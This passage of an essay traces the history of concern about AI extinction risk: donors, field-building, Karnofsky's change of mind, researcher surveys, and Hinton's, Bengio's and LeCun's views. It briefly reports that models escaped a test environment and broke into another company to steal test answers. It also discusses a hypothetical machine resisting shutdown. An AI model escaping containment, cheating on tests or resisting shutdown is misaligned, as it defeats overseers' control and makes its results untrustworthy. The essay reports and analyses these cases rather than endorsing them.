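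A researcher who thought the extinction argument was nonsense could still work on the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), because they occur in weak systems as well as strong ones, anyone can measure whether a solution works, and a company that sells robots would want the solutions anyway. "Concrete Problems" states that accidents can be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios. In the same year, a major machine-learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety.

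Critics can fairly ask whether a fix for a simulated cleaning robot would still work on a system clever enough to understand the test. The approach also let researchers join the field without sharing the worry that started it. When Krueger told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "that's cool" and mention their own subject. They had stopped mocking him, but most showed no interest in whether he was right. A paper on safe exploration is therefore good evidence that its author had joined the field, but we can't infer much from it about whether the author worried about extinction.

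### Is the concern company marketing?

Some critics say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to distract from the harm they already do. The strongest version of this objection is that the concern began with the companies.

The dates rule out this view. In 1959, Good wrote about the extermination of the human race. The Singularity Institute worked on Friendly AI from 2000, ten years before DeepMind existed, and Altman published his warning ten months before OpenAI launched. The concern also wasn't good for business at first. Legg's job applicants thought it was bonkers, and his first safety researcher feared for his career.

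The same dates are evidence against the view that the field began in the companies. Legg had worked for Goertzel and argued with Yudkowsky on his blog, and Altman was recommending Bostrom's book. The companies' founders brought money, working systems and respectability to a concern that other people had already developed.

But the concern's sincere origin does not show that companies raise it disinterestedly today. Tallinn told Hsu's listeners that the head of an AI company could have two reasons for admitting the risk. One is that the leader believes it. The other is that talented staff understand the danger, so a leader who dismisses it loses legitimacy with them and finds it harder to recruit. Tallinn cited the enormous sums that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has paid for AI researchers as some evidence of this, though rivals' high pay would explain those sums equally well. He still thinks many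 of the leaders are sincere. He has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he has an interest in thinking so, but his remark about recruitment does not flatter the leaders.

The founders' main argument is also suspiciously convenient. It holds that if AGI is coming anyway and the wrong people might build it first, a worried person ought to found an AI company. Doing so may also make that person rich. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their 2017 email that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which it later said it needed to attract capital. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk testified that AI would be safe only out of the hands of people trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

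Even cases in which a company gave up something valuable for safety are hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos, that had found security flaws undetected for nearly two decades. Tallinn called this the first serious example of a company resisting the pressure to release everything quickly. The decision was also very good publicity for the model's capabilities. Both safety and publicity may have motivated it, and an outsider has no good way to tell which mattered more.

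### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph statement. They say there is a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, especially once AI systems do most AI research. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the arms race Legg had feared fifteen years earlier. The signatories ask the American government to support international work on ways to slow development together, in case that becomes necessary.

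The page listed 1,171 names early on, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, and three of them, Amodei, Olah and Schulman, are on the list.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the test answers. Krueger told Nolan that he thought many people had signed because of a general unease with several causes (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

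In thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* there is a count of signatories by company on the first evening, set against the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These signatories make up about 4% of the three workforces, though a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Signing was fairly safe, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and it took less nerve than writing Krueger's email did in 2015.

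The signatories disagree about how serious the danger is. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Like the 2015 letter, the statement does not mention extinction. Thezvi, who supports it, thinks the drafters left this out on purpose so that more people could sign. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that they were playing down a danger that might destroy civilisation.

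The letter is good evidence that worry about losing control of AI has spread to senior people in rival companies, but much weaker evidence of how many of them expect a catastrophe. It is even weaker evidence of the views of the 96% who had not signed by the first evening. Some of them are presumably unconcerned, but others may not have seen the letter, or may have kept quiet for reasons like Marta's in 2012.

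## The view that donors and organised recruitment built the field, 2011–2023

In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that he knew of only two to five safety-conscious research groups like the Singularity Institute, according to a transcript both men edited (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Fifteen years later, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement about losing control of AI. The arguments changed much less. Good had already described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and by 2008 Omohundro had explained why almost any goal might be dangerous.

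People who credit donors doubt that arguments can explain the field's growth, because those arguments had persuaded so few people for so long. They point to grants, salaries, career advisers and student groups, and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good.

Critics of the field make this case most often. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, wrote that effective altruism had gained alarming influence and was driving the AI research agenda. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed several researchers who agree with Gebru. One of them, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, described a well-funded "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. He said non-profits connected with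 effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views of AI this was crowding out.

Some insiders describe recruitment almost as bluntly. The LessWrong post *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* refers to "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that a person who recruits two others like themselves has doubled their impact. It also gives the obvious objection that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

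### How the community recruits

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton studied this recruitment in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Ahmed told Hendrix that they chose the subject in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was giving large sums to the field through his Future Fund. At AI events during her time as a graduate student at Berkeley, she had kept meeting a tight-knit group of people who worried about superintelligence. They were not mainstream but were well placed to have influence, and she wanted to see what a lot of money would do for them.

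The study calls these people an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. According to the abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, Ahmed and her colleagues examined four sites:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that AGI is near gives a career adviser a reason to recommend safety research, and someone who takes that advice writes papers that later forecasters cite. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and realises that the same community has shaped most of her major decisions and is now shaping policy too.

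Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that some of them treated this as an ordinary grant without asking what its donor believed. She has met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who say they don't agree with all the ideas but really like the community. She and her colleagues have found forum posts that advise people not to mention a project's connection to the movement.

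This is good evidence of how the community gains and keeps members, but the study is descriptive and can't show how many of them would have joined anyway. Other professions also have career advisers, forums and prizes. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed was presenting early results from an interview study by 2025, and interviews may be a better way to find out why people joined.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed who wrote papers with whom at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers. The equivalent figure for AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias, was 68.2%. Because safety researchers were only slightly more insular than their critics in AI ethics, their insularity on its own is weak evidence that the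 field's recruitment was unusually organised.

### Does it matter where the ideas came from?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres look further back than the donors. The name is an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should count for much more in today's decisions. Émile Torres spent ten years in these movements, often working on AI safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

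1. The drive to build AGI comes largely from these seven connected ideologies.
2. The ideologies have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.
3. As a result, the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism, classism and ableism, remain widespread among people trying to build AGI.
4. These people therefore build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and they use the language of "safety" to avoid being held accountable.

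They conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety. Torres told Hendrix that the field of AI safety "emerged directly out of" the same movement as the companies.

Much historical evidence supports the first premise. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all wrote on the Extropians list, and Legg gave his Halloween talk to transhumanists. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes a researcher at Bostrom's institute who described effective altruism as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". But Torres goes too far in saying that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI. Turing expected machines to take control, and Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine, decades before the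 Extropians list existed.

The usual reply to the rest is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical correlation, and scientists who despise his politics still use correlation. Eugenicists' opinions have no bearing on whether a capable machine would resist being switched off.

I think the reply works against anyone who uses the ancestry to dismiss the risk, but the ancestry still matters. A hundred people who all learned a view in the same place are much weaker evidence for it than a hundred who reached it separately. The ancestry also affects what people mean by their words. Torres points out that writers in this tradition often count our future descendants as part of "humanity", however unlike us they may be, so our species could disappear without what they would call "human extinction". A reader alarmed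 by that has reason to ask what a particular researcher is trying to preserve, but can still object to a machine killing everyone.

### Karnofsky says no, 2007–2012

Karnofsky is the best test of the donor account, because he left a dated record of refusing to support the field before he had a large influence on how one of its main funders spent its money. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he says people who later became effective altruists introduced him to the argument in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He found it fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI would not necessarily be friendly. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish.

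In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he complained that arguments for working on existential risk would sound just as good regardless of the facts about the world or the people asking for money.

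He was also wary of Pascal's mugging, where someone describes an outcome so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. He objected to acting on a probability that nobody could estimate, but not to acting on a small one. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers.

Nick Beckstead, another commenter, compared the problem to voting. A vote in a swing state may have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an American election, but voting can still be reasonable because the result affects so many people. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly reduce existential risk by one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, not counting future generations. He admitted he couldn't show that the figure was right, which was what bothered Karnofsky.

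Dario Amodei joined the call with Tallinn on 10 May 2011. Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn granted this, but he put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease trying to save himself. Even if the time wasn't ideal, he thought doing nothing would be much worse. Amodei thought the leading possibility was that the institute's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI wouldn't apply to what happened. Five years later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

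Karnofsky and Tallinn continued their discussion by email into June, mostly about a machine that Karnofsky modelled on Google Maps. A user would tell it what they wanted, and it would predict the outcome of every possible action, pick the best, display it as a plan and then stop. Google Maps plans a route without driving the car, and Karnofsky likewise saw no need for this machine to act on the world or rewrite its own code.

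Tallinn answered that somebody could turn the machine into an agent by adding a trivial program to carry out its plans, and that competing groups would be under pressure to do so. He also asked what would stop it from causing harm while it worked on a very hard question. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be "enormously dangerous", but mainly because its owner could use it to take over the world. He thought research on Friendly AI would do little about that danger.

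So by 2011 he already believed that AI might be catastrophic, but he disagreed with the institute about what the catastrophe would look like. He told Tallinn he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) set out all his objections on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He argued that the institute's claims were wrong and badly argued, that its work might even make a catastrophe more likely, and that its staff had not shown they were suited to the task. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, had read a draft. He agreed that some of the complaints were correct and that the institute had never answered the others clearly in writing.

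Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that designing a safe "tool" is not much easier than designing a safe agent, even if it sounds safer in English. A systems administrator doubted the distinction because he routinely writes programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, lets them act on their own so that he doesn't have to respond each time.

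### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in machine learning. He gradually got the impression that their colleagues had no strong counterarguments to concerns about AI risk, but were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. In January 2014, GiveWell's project for riskier giving, which later became Open Philanthropy, began a brief investigation of AI risk.

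*Superintelligence* came out that summer, and the reaction astonished him. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made the institute's old arguments more carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, the published criticisms seemed weak to him, he saw no researchers use his own distinction between tools and agents, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Early in 2015, reports from that January's conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that the risk was real.

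Karnofsky (2016) announced the change on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, which summarised the longer account. By then he had dropped his main objection, that the experts' silence meant they had an answer. He now thought there were no experts on the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. He had also stopped believing that supporters relied on tiny probabilities, because the ones he knew best were prepared to argue for a chance of at least 1% or 10%. He also thought MIRI had become better run.

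He kept more of his old position than people sometimes assume. He still didn't accept arguments that relied on infinitesimal chances. He thought less of the tool idea than before, because machine learning seemed to make agents easier to build than he had expected, but he didn't think the idea was hopeless. He said it was "far from a settled case" that the cause was important or that early preparations would look worthwhile. He still objected to some of the people, ideas and organisations in effective altruism.

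Neither of the conditions Karnofsky had given Tallinn was clearly met. No consensus of experts had appeared, and he doesn't describe any single argument that won him over. He had deferred to experts he assumed had an answer, and stopped when he found that they had not studied the question. That was reasonable, but learning that nobody has an answer is a weaker reason for alarm than a demonstration of the danger would be. Taillandier and colleagues also note that Open Philanthropy's investigation consisted of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already warned of global catastrophes. Karnofsky's contacts in machine learning partly corrected for this.

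Critics can reasonably ask whether his friends persuaded him. He considered the question and called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, but people are not good judges of how much their friends influence them. By then he shared a house with Beckstead, who had argued with him in the comments in 2010 and had since worked at Bostrom's institute and joined Open Philanthropy. On the other hand, he had known effective altruists since 2007 and had spent about seven years telling them they were wrong.

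Earlier donors had helped to pay for the book and the conference that persuaded him, though money didn't influence him directly, since he was the one giving it. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at an institute that opened with a private gift, and a non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found organised the Puerto Rico conference.

Karnofsky then published a plan for organised recruitment. It is the best evidence for the critics, who would otherwise have to infer such a plan from forum posts. He wrote that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is to promote the growth of communities that share the philanthropist's values, and he cited a history of the American conservative legal movement as an example. Open Philanthropy would now make grants to help effective altruism grow, and Beckstead would lead the work.

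### Which came first, the money or the people?

The funding figures are incomplete, but the change around 2015 is large enough to be clear. In 2012, someone speaking for the Singularity Institute commented under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that the institute's donations were still below $2 million a year. The later figures for Musk and Open Philanthropy come from Taillandier and colleagues.

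| Date | Funding |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The Singularity Institute seeks donors to match a $10,000 grant |
| 2010 | Tallinn and Edwin Evans offer to match donations to it, up to $125,000 |
| 2012 | Its donations are still below $2 million a year |
| 2015 | MIRI and Bostrom's institute each have about $1 million a year |
| 2015 | Elon Musk gives the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research |
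| 2016–2023 | Open Philanthropy directs more than $270 million to AI safety research |

Musk's gift alone could have paid for both MIRI and Bostrom's institute for five years. Karnofsky worried that it had left nothing useful for Open Philanthropy to fund. In 2015, after looking closely at the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals, he decided to contribute, presumably because there were still good applicants to fund. Over the next eight years, Open Philanthropy spent an average of about $34 million a year, roughly seventeen times the combined 2015 budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. It gave $14 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, which already had far larger pledges from other donors.

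Estimates of the number of people are worse, because they count different things. Tallinn's two to five groups in 2011 can't have employed many researchers. For 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose conference papers were about safety rather than ethics, but only 1,233 of them had written more than one paper. They searched for keywords and had a language model check the results. They count work on robustness and security as safety, so many of these authors may never have worried about extinction. Even if only a tenth of the 1,233 did, the field had grown a great deal, and most of that growth probably came after the funding.

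The critics would predict that order, but it doesn't prove that the money caused the growth. AI improved enormously in the same years, and companies began hiring safety researchers at their own expense. Metcalf thinks AI ethics lacks the money and coherence of AI safety, yet Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety. A field concerned with the harms of AI could evidently grow large in these years without effective altruism's donors, although ethics had its own funders.

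The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was an imperfect test of the donor account. It ended the Future Fund, which was less than a year old. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors, while they were still working on their study, why it would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. She told Hendrix that the community was bigger than ever by 2024, so the field did not depend on that one donor. But Open Philanthropy was still making grants, and ChatGPT came out the same month that FTX went bankrupt, so we can't tell what would have happened if all the donors had left at a quieter time.

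### The people who came before the money

Defenders of the field reply that its first members can't have joined for the money, because there was hardly any. The members of SL4 wrote without pay, Atkins and Tallinn paid to take part, and DeepMind's first safety researcher feared the work would damage his career. On this view, other people's arguments had persuaded the donors that the work was valuable, and the donors then funded more of it.

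The early institute was also bad at recruiting. In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, one volunteer recalled offering to help run the organisation. Staff said the volunteer was "too competent" for that and should start another business. When Muehlhauser took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody from it had ever asked them for advice. The institute wasn't clearly short of money either. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that it seemed to have enough for what it was doing, and Karnofsky had understood its representatives to say much the same.

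The defenders therefore have the better explanation for the years before about 2014. People were persuaded first and small sums followed, but the money still mattered. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he couldn't run the institute, that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either, and that it survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. Without those donations, his ideas would still have been online, but there might have been no organisation for Karnofsky to criticise.

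The critics' account explains more of the field's growth from 2015 onward. Arguments can explain why a few hundred people cared about AI risk, but graduate students also needed funding to work on it. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might work on AI safety if he were "a better person", but that he would then stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students. He had heard the arguments and was at least half persuaded, and a grant could let someone in his position lead a research group on AI safety.

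Recruitment also changed what persuaded people. A graduate student in the same study at first rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind because of population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the welfare of possible future people should count. It changed his view of how much was at stake, a question that effective altruists discuss constantly but most computer scientists never need to consider.

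## Whether arguments or working AI systems changed minds

The graduate student who changed his mind because of population ethics had not seen a computer do anything new. Yudkowsky had not either when he became convinced that AI could kill everyone, and no AI system at the time was close to being able to do so. Some people think these cases are typical and that the field grew because people were persuaded by an argument about machines nobody had built. Others think most AI researchers were unmoved by the argument until AI systems began to work.

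The two explanations imply that people changed their minds at different times. If arguments persuaded them, they should have become concerned soon after meeting a good version of the argument, regardless of what AI could do at the time. These changes of mind would be spread over decades, with clusters after publications such as *Superintelligence* in 2014. If working systems persuaded them, people who had known the argument for years should have changed their minds at about the same time, shortly after a surprising advance in AI. Possible examples are the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, which alarmed Krueger, and the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, followed by the more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023.

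Even if many researchers became concerned in 2023, the timing would not show whether arguments or working systems changed their minds, because ChatGPT also brought the argument for AI risk into the newspapers. Someone who first heard the argument that spring encountered it at the same time as ChatGPT. The most useful cases are people who already knew the argument, including two of the most famous AI researchers.

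### Hinton had accepted most of the argument by 2015

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Khatchadourian quoted Hinton's earlier opinion in *The Doomsday Invention*. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, but he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. He also remarked that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

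In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but "Obviously, I no longer think that." Kahn (2023) reports in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* that Hinton said models such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had changed his mind. He now believed people might stumble into dangerous superintelligence at any time in the next two decades.

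He gave *MIT Technology Review* two reasons that month. One was that GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any person has, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. The other was that identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it immediately, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly.

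Only the first of Hinton's reasons depended on a working system. The second relied on computers' ability to copy files exactly, which they already had in Good's day. Hinton has said that he came to appreciate the importance of exact copying while trying to design low-energy computers that would give it up. Even the best-known change of mind of 2023 was therefore partly due to a new argument. Hinton's views changed most on when AI would become cleverer than people. He had doubted since at least 2015 that people could control something cleverer than themselves, but he had thought the problem belonged to another generation.

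### Bengio knew the argument for eight years

Bengio had argued about AI risk with Krueger in January 2015, when he thought the alarm came from science fiction. He met the argument again in 2019, in a public Facebook debate between Stuart Russell and LeCun. Russell said that a machine sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Bengio asked LeCun how he would answer. So Bengio knew Omohundro's reasoning and thought it deserved a reply, but he did not start campaigning.

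In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That July he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as seeing, in 2023, a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

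Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop, and that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He has since said that he had read the warnings, including Russell's *Human Compatible*, but ignored them partly because he wanted to feel good about his research. Krueger had suspected the same of his colleagues in Montreal. Bengio has also said that thinking about his grandson's future made the danger feel personal, an influence that was neither an argument nor a new AI capability. He is recalling his motives while trying to explain what he now sees as a mistake, so they are less certain than the dates.

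Yoshua Bengio's current argument doesn't require a high probability of disaster. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, and that losing control of AI could be as severe as human extinction. Anyone could have made this argument in 2015, but it is much easier to ignore when the event seems a century away.

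On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio headed the signatories of a one-sentence statement. They urged the world to count preventing human extinction from AI among its priorities, together with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Krueger had proposed the statement, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published it. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei also signed. Unlike the letters of 2015 and 2026, the statement explicitly mentions extinction. It gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it sincerely.

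### LeCun saw the same systems

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign, though he understood language models as well as Hinton and Bengio did. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

His first reason is that language models are not close to human intelligence. They learn mostly from text, so they know little about the physical world, and he thinks researchers will need quite different designs before a machine can reason and plan as well as a cat, let alone a person. His second reason is that intelligence doesn't create a desire for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history. His third reason is that engineers will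 build limits into a machine's objectives and correct its faults as they go, as they did with aircraft.

Progress since 2023 has weakened LeCun's first reason. The standard answer to his second is Russell's coffee machine, which would resist being switched off even without any wish to dominate. LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This reply draws on his third reason, which, like Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows, is harder to dismiss because designers might well notice a fault in time.

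LeCun had published the second reason by 2019, and GPT-4 was hardly evidence against it or the third. People can learn from a chatbot that capable machines are coming sooner than expected, but not whether a much more capable one would resist control or whether its makers would notice. Better systems were enough to alarm Hinton, who had already accepted that part of the argument for AI risk, but not LeCun, who had rejected it.

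### Did researchers in general change their minds?

Three famous men are a poor sample of a field with tens of thousands of members. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led a series of surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences, including one before and one after ChatGPT's release.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first of these surveys, from 2016, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

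AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with authors from the same two conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues extended it to six conferences and journals in October 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
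| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

Researchers' expected date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months. Their median estimate of the probability of disaster did not change. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

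Public debate changed far more than researchers' survey answers did. The headline of Kahn's May 2023 article was that concern about "extremely bad" AI risks was growing, but his evidence included the 2022 survey, whose median was the same as in 2016. He also described the respondents as working in some of the most prominent AI laboratories, when they were simply people who had published at two conferences.

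Researchers changed their minds about safety research before ChatGPT. The share who wanted more of it rose by about twenty percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by one point in the following year. The rise may have come early in that period. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found 68% in favour in 2019, based on 524 replies and a 17% response rate, though they defined AI safety more broadly. By then, *Concrete Problems* had also given researchers reasons unrelated to extinction to want such work.

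### Why the 5% did not move

This is partly because the main question is about what will happen *if* high-level machine intelligence exists, while ChatGPT mainly affected people's views on when it will. Suppose a researcher thinks such machines have a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if they arrive, a 10% chance of bringing catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from them by 2050 is then 20% × 10%, or 2%. If a new system leads the researcher to raise the chance of arrival by 2050 to 60%, the chance of catastrophe by then triples to 6%, but the answer to Grace's question is still 10%. Hinton's change of mind was largely about timing, so it would hardly have changed his answer to this question.

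In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% both times, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. But the question has no deadline, so the answers need not change when researchers expect advanced AI sooner. The 2023 survey added a version limited to the next hundred years, but there is no 2022 figure to compare it with. A hundred years is also too long to isolate the change in the median forecast for human-level AI, which moved from 2060 to 2047. A question about the next twenty years would have been more informative.

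The figures are also imprecise. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The median for extinction from AI of any kind was 5%, though it can't be less probable than extinction from one particular cause. Different people answered the two questions, and many of them were probably choosing between round numbers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers' expertise may make their answers less sensitive to wording, but a median of 5% could mean little more than that they thought extinction was unlikely and wouldn't rule it out.

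Critics have suspected that worried people were more willing to reply. Grace responded in a 2025 guide to the survey's methods that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents received $50, and that the median was also 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, but that seems unlikely to have produced this pattern.

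Her answer is good, but it fits poorly with both explanations of how minds changed. People who had barely considered the subject had the same median answer as everyone else, so they had apparently reached 5% without studying the argument. The median was already 5% in 2016, when no system resembled ChatGPT.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 saw about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad". That looks more pessimistic than the 2016 results, but the comparison doesn't help much because the respondents included people attending AGI conferences, who had already shown an unusual interest in the subject. The same caution applies to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event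 on AI risk. Before the event, the audience put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the researchers' figure.

AI has changed greatly since 2023, and researchers' views may have changed with it. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but had not published the results when she wrote her guide in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 figures to compare answers from 241 AI models with those of AI researchers. The best evidence of researchers' views is therefore three years old.

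### How many had heard the argument?

If most researchers had never heard the argument, their lack of concern is weak evidence of how persuasive it is. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers to look into this. Gates published eleven conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) and mentioned 86 more from a formal study. Gates emailed researchers without an introduction, paid them, and spent 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom explaining reasons to worry about advanced AI and listening to their objections.

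One reader of the transcripts commented that many AI researchers know the arguments well and that, in the reader's experience, many had read at least part of *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most of the people interviewed had not heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world fifty years ahead. The published transcripts gave a misleading impression because five of the eleven interviewees were mostly senior people whom Gates had chosen for their views on safety. The other six, like most of the larger sample, had simply published at one of two big conferences.

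Gates gave no count, but the reply fits what Krueger found in Montreal in 2013. It is also rather surprising, because by early 2022 the argument had been in a bestselling book for more than seven years and in the standard AI textbook for more than twelve. People who believe that arguments change minds can say that most researchers still hadn't encountered one. But busy researchers often skip arguments about machines that seem a century away, so unimpressive systems could be the reason so few had encountered one.

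### Does knowing the argument make people worry?

Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, tried to measure the connection in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed, and most were academics. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

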